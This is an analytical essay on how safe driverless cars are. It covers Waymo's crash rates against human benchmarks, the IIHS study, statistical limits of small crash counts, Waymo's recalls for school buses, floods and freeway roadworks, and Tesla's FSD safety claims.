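Waymo's taxis have no safety driver to prevent a crash, unlike the test cars of Wayve and Nuro. Federal rules require operators to report their crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate and compare it with human drivers' rate.

### Waymo's figures and its human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That works out at three serious crashes instead of an expected 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of about 1,024. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

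| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of total mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

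Both adjustments are reasonable, but they tend to make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figure for serious crashes doesn't use that correction. The weighting by district seems to matter most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 is about five times the rate that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calculated for the wider urban area. Even so, Waymo's rate there would be about half the institute's human rate of 1.27, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes.

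Researchers from Waymo, the institute and elsewhere have written a checklist for such comparisons, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It recommends that comparisons cover the same kinds of road, place and crash for driverless cars and human drivers, and that they account for companies reporting far more minor bumps than people do. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean very different numbers of crashes avoided. A fleet that improves from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash avoids two crashes in every million miles, while one that improves from 750,000 to a million avoids only a third of a crash.

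Waymo also warns against comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with a human rate that counts crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once every 100 miles is doing as well as they are, but its crash rate looks twice as high as the human rate of one per 200 miles.

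### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, dealt with the reporting problem by reading the crash reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicate records of the same event left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate touching a car. It also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes.

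For each of these crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

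An obvious weakness of this comparison is that it depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. The 736 crashes included 372 with a driverless Waymo, and the researchers set aside 308 of those as too minor. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would need to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308, or nearly half, which seems unlikely. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the records of 16% of the dismissed crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. Counting only the "yes" crashes would put Waymo 88% below the human rate.

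Waymo's cars were stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers thought a Waymo was the main cause in five, or possibly ten. In two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but the difference could be due to chance. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, though with only three such crashes the true figure could be far lower or more than three times as high.

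The results also varied by city. The last column here follows from the rates in the study.

| City | Waymo's reportable crashes | All reportable crashes, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

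The IIHS press release gives 4% for Austin, presumably because of rounding. San Francisco's results look much worse than Phoenix's for crashes overall but almost the same for injury crashes. One likely reason is that police in the two places record different shares of minor crashes. Arizona requires a report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California. Injuries occurred in 53% of recorded human-driver crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco's records leave out more minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are.

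The study's data exclude freeways and end in 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it has now. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82%.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. Teoh and colleagues caution that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do.

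These results apply to only one company. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), most operators do not disclose their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates. Tesla does publish safety figures, but mainly for cars with a person at the wheel.

### How much a few crashes can show

Austin's rate in the institute's study came from two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With a true rate of r crashes per mile, the chance of exactly k crashes in n miles is

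P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

If Waymo's true crash rate in Austin had been 68% below the human rate, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.6, and the chance of two or more would have been about one in eight. The Austin result is therefore no reason to think Waymo drove worse there. By June 2026 its cars had covered 21 million miles in the city, and by Waymo's count their injury rate was 84% below the benchmark.

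The same formula lets us estimate an upper limit on the crash rate when a fleet has recorded no crashes. The chance of no crashes in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate r is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it has had none in either city. In Los Angeles, having no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles means a rate below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles, which is only enough to show that the rate is below about 0.35. That limit is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta record so far is compatible with Waymo being no better than human drivers at avoiding serious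 crashes.

Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to demonstrate its safety. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than theirs. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the relative error in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, and that precision requires about 96 deaths.

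Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, so they must have passed 275 million in July 2026, but not without a death. At least three fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars:

- In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour ploughed into cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, as Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes. It killed a person in one car, which was pushed into an empty Waymo.
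- A motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist, according to City Journal.
- In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas threw a pedestrian into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 miles an hour. The police said that nobody was at fault, Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

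The count may rise, because a crash on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

A Waymo does not seem to have caused any of the three deaths. Leaving these crashes out would still make the comparison unfair, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

For a rough comparison, the institute's data show that human drivers in its four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June would have included about six fatal crashes, but there were two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, two or fewer would still happen about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes, but it falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Waymo says it hasn't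 driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

### The dispute over New York's taxis

In July 2026, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argued that Waymo should be compared with New York's professional drivers because it would replace them. The report came from the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College research programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. But its rate of crashes involving a death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs.

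That second figure compared three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles with 16 crashes by New York's for-hire vehicles in 1.75 billion miles. One of the three was the San Francisco crash in which the Tesla hit the waiting cars. With so few crashes, the uncertainty was large. City Journal quotes the report's 95% confidence intervals as 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet. These overlap too much to show which fleet was safer.

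City Journal also found a more serious fault in the report. For all vehicles in New York, the report counted about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. For the for-hire fleet, it counted 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal, which would mean that for-hire drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone.

The two figures used different definitions. The city's taxi regulator counts an injury only if it threatens life or is likely to cause long-term disability, while the wider category also includes fractures and concussions. If for-hire vehicles had the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as other traffic, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, not 16. Waymo's rate would then be about an eighth of theirs.

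The safety analysis was retracted in August. An editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, quotes the authors as citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. The revised report finds that Waymo has 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury, according to Nessen (2026), *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. The 87% figure is almost exactly what City Journal's rough correction implied. If it is still based on three Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%.

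Professional drivers were still a reasonable comparison. Open Plans now calls Waymo's early safety record encouraging but wants more miles in more conditions. The revised figures are also limited because they compare Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, which better definitions can't fix. Waymo has tested only eight cars in New York, all with a person behind the wheel. A Waymo spokesman told Nessen that the company itself cautions against comparisons that "extrapolate Waymo's safety performance from one place to another".

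### Whether low crash rates show that the driving transfers

The best evidence for transfer is that Waymo's injury rate varies little between areas. It ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 crashes per million miles across the five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Differences in police reporting explain some of the human range, but driving conditions in San Francisco and Phoenix also differ greatly. A system that had only memorised Phoenix's wide streets could not have achieved such similar rates in all five areas.

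The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed the same as the service has grown. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure after 220 million, when it first included Atlanta. The reduction was still 82% at 271 million miles.

Crash rates also provide some evidence about the long tail of rare events. In the invented example based on Koopman's argument, a fleet meets 100 surprises of rare kinds in every million miles. If Waymo's cars met that many, fewer than one in a hundred could have ended in an injury, since the cars have only 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes. Either the cars respond safely to most unfamiliar events, or remote staff help them in time, or such events are less common than critics think, but the crash data can't show which.

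However, none of this driving is zero-shot. The cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The company also sends cars with human drivers to gather local data, as it has been doing in Tokyo, and removes the drivers only after tests have gone well. A city's streets are therefore largely in-distribution by the time it appears in the crash figures, and a city where the tests went badly would never appear. The low rates in five areas show that Waymo can repeat this process, but they don't show how its policy would drive without it.

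Driverless fleets have also driven in a limited range of conditions. Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that robotaxis have operated in good weather, on well-defined roads and at low density, so their record is little guide to how they would perform in New York. The description of roads and density fits Phoenix better than San Francisco, where Waymo has driven about 30% of its miles. The point about weather is stronger, since Waymo acknowledges that none of the five areas gets much snow.

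The figures also do not cover freeways. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on them after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Its good record on city streets evidently did not carry over to freeways. Crash rates can also miss failures that injure nobody, including some that have led to recalls, and may never include a car that stops when its software cannot handle a situation.

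If unfamiliar streets make Waymo's cars less safe, the effect should be largest in the first weeks of a new service, but crashes are too rare to show it. At its usual rate, Waymo can expect 0.7 injury crashes in its first million driverless miles in a city. At twice that rate, it could expect 1.3, a difference too small to detect in one city's record. Even after 8.6 million miles, Atlanta's seven injury crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from half to two and a half times Waymo's average.

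## Unusual road situations that driverless cars have mishandled

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but a car can make a dangerous mistake without hitting anyone. Some of these mistakes become public through recalls. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and correct it. Waymo owns its driverless cars and can update them remotely, so it usually carries out recalls by changing the cars' software or restricting where they may drive.

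Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Unlike crash statistics, the filings include Waymo's explanations of the cars' behaviour, though these are only a few sentences long and the company wrote them itself.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and wait until it has finished loading. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a driverless Waymo had come out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, turned left across the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and driven past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

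In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars drove past stopped school buses. The cars are designed to avoid blocking what Waymo calls priority vehicles, which include school buses. The problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way. In the earliest case Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back.

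Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. It believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo refused a request from Austin's school district to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

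The violations continued. In December the district provided a car park and seven buses of different makes for Waymo to test its software, according to a trade article in Oregon Legislature records. By 20 January the district had counted 24 violations in total. The district's help in December is probably the failed attempt that Koopman cites.

The best-documented later violation occurred on 12 January 2026, when a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly answered a query from a Waymo in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past, and a fourth passed while the Waymo was waiting for an answer. The Waymo stayed where it was until the assistant replied, then drove on, and the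 car behind it followed. The recall had not addressed this cause, a remote assistant's error.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA had found "a large number" of school-bus incidents, most of them after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

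Both statements can be true. The later incidents may have happened mainly between November and March. If so, the first fix was inadequate, but a later change may have worked. A lack of citations is only moderate evidence that a later change worked, because someone has to record a violation and issue the citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

NHTSA's finding doesn't show that the fix had no effect either. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when the fix was complete. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following four, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen from 10 to 7.5. But a successful fix should have left very few incidents.

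### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

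The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, then, this weakness probably did not come from a recent update.

Waymo's report does not explain why its cars might slow for a flood on a fast road but fail to stop. One plausible explanation is that slowing is the right response to nearly all the water a car meets. A driver slows more for a deeper puddle, but must stop if the water could float or stall the car. Training on many shallow crossings could teach a policy to slow down more as the water gets deeper, but not when to stop. The developers' case relies on interpolation, which works badly when the right action changes so abruptly. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, so the system may have wrongly rated it as more dangerous than driving on.

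On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather information and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy. The restrictions make another such incident less likely, but if a water main burst on a dry day, a car with only these restrictions would respond to the water as the one in San Antonio did.

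### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before that, so roadworks were hardly new to them. Waymo has reported these incidents:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
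|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix of cars passing ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes closed for construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involving closed lanes | – |
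| 9 November | Three more | Paused freeway rides in all its markets after California's ban |

Waymo concluded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars in the Phoenix incidents had not recognised the closure signs. The Bay Area cars drove between the cones that marked off the closed lane. Waymo concluded that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. One passenger quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and left the police behind.

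The June update improved recognition of construction zones and prioritised them over other hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever the system detected that it might be in one, which is sensible because the response doesn't require a certain detection. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and public rides returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July.

By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. On 5 November three of them drove into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. It drove briefly onto the hard shoulder before an officer blocked it.

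California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

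Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice. One recall concerned closed lanes, and Waymo had no final fix for it. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that problem with new software (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November the cars were still off the freeways, except for tests with a trained specialist on board. NHTSA had not opened any newer investigation of Waymo by 2 December.

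The table lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, counting each Bay Area car separately, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. We can't calculate the incident rate per mile because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods. If it drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate fell by more than two thirds, which would still be a poor result for a fix meant to keep cars away from road workers.

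### Failures of perception, judgement and rule knowledge

In most of these incidents, a car either kept going when it should have stopped or entered an area it should have stayed out of. The causes differ, and so do the implications for machine learning.

| Situation | Did the system detect the hazard? | What went wrong | Likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | No | It missed the closure signs | Perception |
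| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Possibly in some cases | It missed the zone or ranked another hazard above it | Perception, judgement or both |
| Flood in San Antonio | Yes | It slowed but did not stop | Judgement |
| School buses before the fix | Yes | It moved off to avoid blocking a vehicle | Judgement |
| Police hand signals | Not stated | It did not stay stopped | Possibly rule knowledge |
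| Police traffic break | Not stated | It tried to overtake | Possibly rule knowledge |

More varied training data is most likely to help with failures of perception. A network trained on many kinds of closure sign, in different positions and light, is more likely to recognise a new one. These failures fit the critics' account of edge cases, but developers have a credible way to reduce them.

A car can detect everything around it and still respond wrongly because its driving system lacks the relevant traffic rule. In a traffic break, for example, a police officer slows all the lanes behind a patrol car, often by weaving across them. A driver who has never heard of the practice may treat the police car as an unusually slow vehicle and try to get round it. Engineers can write such a rule by hand once they know it is missing. A model pretrained on text may already contain the rule, since traffic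 manuals explain police signals, but the system still has to apply it to the scene in front of the car.

More images would help least with failures of judgement. Before Waymo's fix, the cars that stopped for a school bus had recognised it. Their software then had two conflicting requirements, to stay stopped for the bus and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, and it followed the wrong one. The fix resolved that conflict, but others may remain, because a system with 20 such requirements has 190 pairs of them. The San Antonio car also detected the flood, so it would have passed a test that covered only recognising deep water.

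In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is also investigating this case, to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school. The finding will be relevant to the argument about rare events, because general caution should protect a car that meets something unfamiliar.

These cases are not a clean test of end-to-end learning because Waymo's design combines large networks with maps and a validation layer, and the recall reports do not identify which parts were learned. The school-bus fault may even be evidence against the modular approach, since a change to the prediction software disrupted a separate feature that relied on its output. End-to-end developers blame this kind of problem on hand-designed boundaries between modules. However, a single network can also lose a skill when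 its developers retrain it.

The school-bus fault was largely a regression, meaning that an update broke something that had worked before. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, and school buses are common, so the fault was not simply a failure to handle something new. The flood and the traffic break are better examples of situations that a policy may rarely have encountered in training.

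### How remote assistance and driving limits hide the policy's ability

Waymo's cars can ask remote assistants for advice, as the one in Austin did. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the assistants' role around school buses and the criteria for letting a car pass a bus. The June fix for construction zones also relied partly on making more remote assistance available.

There seems to be no public figure for how often Waymo's cars ask for help, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the policy handles unusual scenes without it. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unusual scenes, and its policy would mishandle 100 of them without help. The cars ask for advice in 150 scenes, including 80 of those 100, and the assistants give bad advice in three. The public sees 23 failures, made up of the 20 scenes in which the car should have asked but didn't and the three in which it received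 bad advice. A policy that never asked for help and mishandled only 23 scenes would have the same public record, but it would generalise far better.

It is useful for a driverless car to detect when it may be misinterpreting a scene, so that it can stop and send a question to an assistant. The cars in Phoenix drove past the closure signs without recognising them, and an assistant can't correct a mistake that neither the car nor anyone else has detected.

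Limits on where cars may drive have a similar effect on the record. Waymo introduced or tightened such limits at least four times in 2026, once for floods and three times for freeways. These were responsible decisions, and the operational design domain exists for this purpose. But a car that stays off flooded roads will have no flood incidents, whether or not its driving policy has improved. The company can also enter planned roadworks in its maps so that a car avoids them without having to recognise the cones. This makes the car safer, but its record then doesn't show how it would handle roadworks that appeared without notice.

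### Whether fleet-wide fixes can replace generalisation

Waymo's defenders can fairly reply that human drivers also fail in these situations. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, and the Waymo waited while four of them went by before passing it too. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the December recall.

A proper comparison would need the number of violations per stopped school bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each of its cars had encountered, but neither the query nor Waymo's public reply gives a rate. A lower rate for Waymo would show that its cars were safer around buses, but not that they could work out the right response to an unfamiliar scene, because most people who pass a stopped school bus presumably know the rule and are impatient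 or not paying attention.

The other reply is that a driverless fleet can learn collectively. A driver who gets a ticket may stop for every school bus afterwards, but other drivers learn very little from it. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in more than 3,000 cars within 12 days and its construction-zone fix in more than 3,800 within 14 days. If every mistake by one car led to a correction in all of them, the policy would need less ability to handle new situations, because the fleet would soon have corrections for most of them.

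The school-bus record only partly supports this. Shared software spread the fault as efficiently as the fix, since one release made the same mistake possible in every car. In a similar case in April, a malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to The Next Web. Human errors are more varied, so a single cause rarely makes thousands of drivers fail in the same way.

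The fix also took a long time to work, if it has worked. The first known incident was in September 2025, and Waymo says the citations stopped only in March 2026. Violations continued while the company diagnosed the fault, updated every car and tested the software with real buses.

School buses are also about as favourable a case as a company could get, because its cars meet them constantly and Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations. Rarer situations would provide far fewer examples to learn from. Suppose a company needs 25 incidents to get a fix right, roughly the number of violations Austin had counted by January, and its cars drive four million miles a week, as Waymo's do now.

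| How often the situation causes an incident | Time to collect 25 incidents |
|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 miles | 4 or 5 days |
| Once in 10 million miles | About 14 months |
| Once in a billion miles | About 120 years |

A larger fleet would shorten these times in proportion. Simulation could shorten them much more if engineers can turn one incident into thousands of realistic variations, as Waymo hopes to do with its world model. But the engineers have to decide what to vary. After the spring incidents, they had 13 examples of cars entering closed freeway lanes, yet the June update did not prevent the 11 incidents in the autumn.

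## Developers' claims and independent evidence

US law requires Waymo to file its recall reports. Most other safety claims in this dispute are voluntary, so the company making the claim also chooses the test, what counts as a failure and the comparison group. It also helps to know who measured the results and what they left out. Tesla is a useful case because it makes large claims and publishes enough information for outsiders to check some of them.

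### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

Tesla sells its customers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that a driver has to supervise. After Tesla launched its Austin taxis in June 2025, its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and the chair of its board repeated the claim to shareholders. In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated such claims or requested the data and method behind them.

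Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's North American figures from February 2026. The first row is based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles.

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD, with a person supervising | 5.3 million | – |
| A person, in a Tesla with active safety features such as automatic braking | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
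| The average US driver | 660,000 | 8 times |

The claim of roughly tenfold safety depends on the last row. In its own cars, Tesla mainly counts a major collision when an airbag or similar device goes off. For the US average, it divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many towed cars have no airbag deployment, so the human figure includes milder crashes. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* overstates this difference by describing the human figure as including minor bumps of every kind. Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest match among the federal sources it considered. The senators reply that federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes.

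The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that any new car has. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a dangerous manoeuvre and crashed eight seconds later, the crash would not count against FSD. Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them to Tesla. However, the human average omits crashes that nobody reported to the police, which biases the comparison against Tesla.

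Tesla's main defence is that its comparison with the US average only supports a more direct one, between FSD and people driving Teslas by hand. I think this is a fair reply to the objections about old cars and crash definitions, because all the cars are Teslas and the same sensors record their crashes. But the direct comparison gives FSD an advantage of 2.4 times, not ten. When Koopman made the same comparison with Tesla's highway figures from November 2025, the advantage fell from 5.9 times to 1.8.

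FSD is also used more on highways. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, the safety evidence it prepared for European regulators, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on highways in 2025, compared with 46% of manual miles. Tesla estimates that major collisions in the US are, on average, about three times as frequent per mile on other roads. If FSD were exactly as safe as a person on every type of road, its larger share of highway miles would still make its overall collision rate about 16% lower. That effect is too small to explain a rate less than half that of manual driving.

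The same document compares collisions on similar types of road. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features on main roads, 50% fewer on busy local roads and 40% fewer on minor ones. Its advantage on main roads is tenfold only when compared with early Teslas that lack those features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results should not be read "as causal estimates". People may switch FSD on when driving is easy, and Koopman cites reports that it switches itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers.

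Supervised FSD is probably associated with fewer major collisions than manual driving in the same cars, by a factor of perhaps two or three, though an unknown part of that difference comes from when people choose to use it. The collision rate doesn't show how well the policy drives alone, because it also depends on the supervising driver. Suppose a policy would cause a major collision every 10,000 miles without intervention, and its driver prevents 998 of every 1,000. Together they would have one every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's figure. A policy ten times better, with a less attentive driver who prevents 980 of every 1,000, would have the same collision rate.

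Carscoops reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures were based on US data and the assumption that every vehicle was replaced by a Tesla using FSD.

### "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles

Tesla's driverless taxis are a better test of the policy because nobody in the car can correct it. On 22 July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy told investors that the taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents", as Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. He said any reported crashes involved other vehicles hitting a stationary Tesla.

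In April the claim had been "zero incidents", without the word "notable", according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). That seems to have been accurate, since the first federal reports of driverless Tesla crashes date from May. There had been nine crashes by the end of July, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) in Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company. Elluswamy may well be right that other drivers caused them, but crash figures from Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety include crashes regardless of fault.

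Even if the claim means that there were no crashes at all, 380,000 miles is too few to show that Tesla's cars crash less often than human drivers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/0.38, or about 7.9 crashes per million miles. The human rate in the institute's study was 4.06 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles and would have none about one time in five. Tesla would have needed about 740,000 miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars did better.

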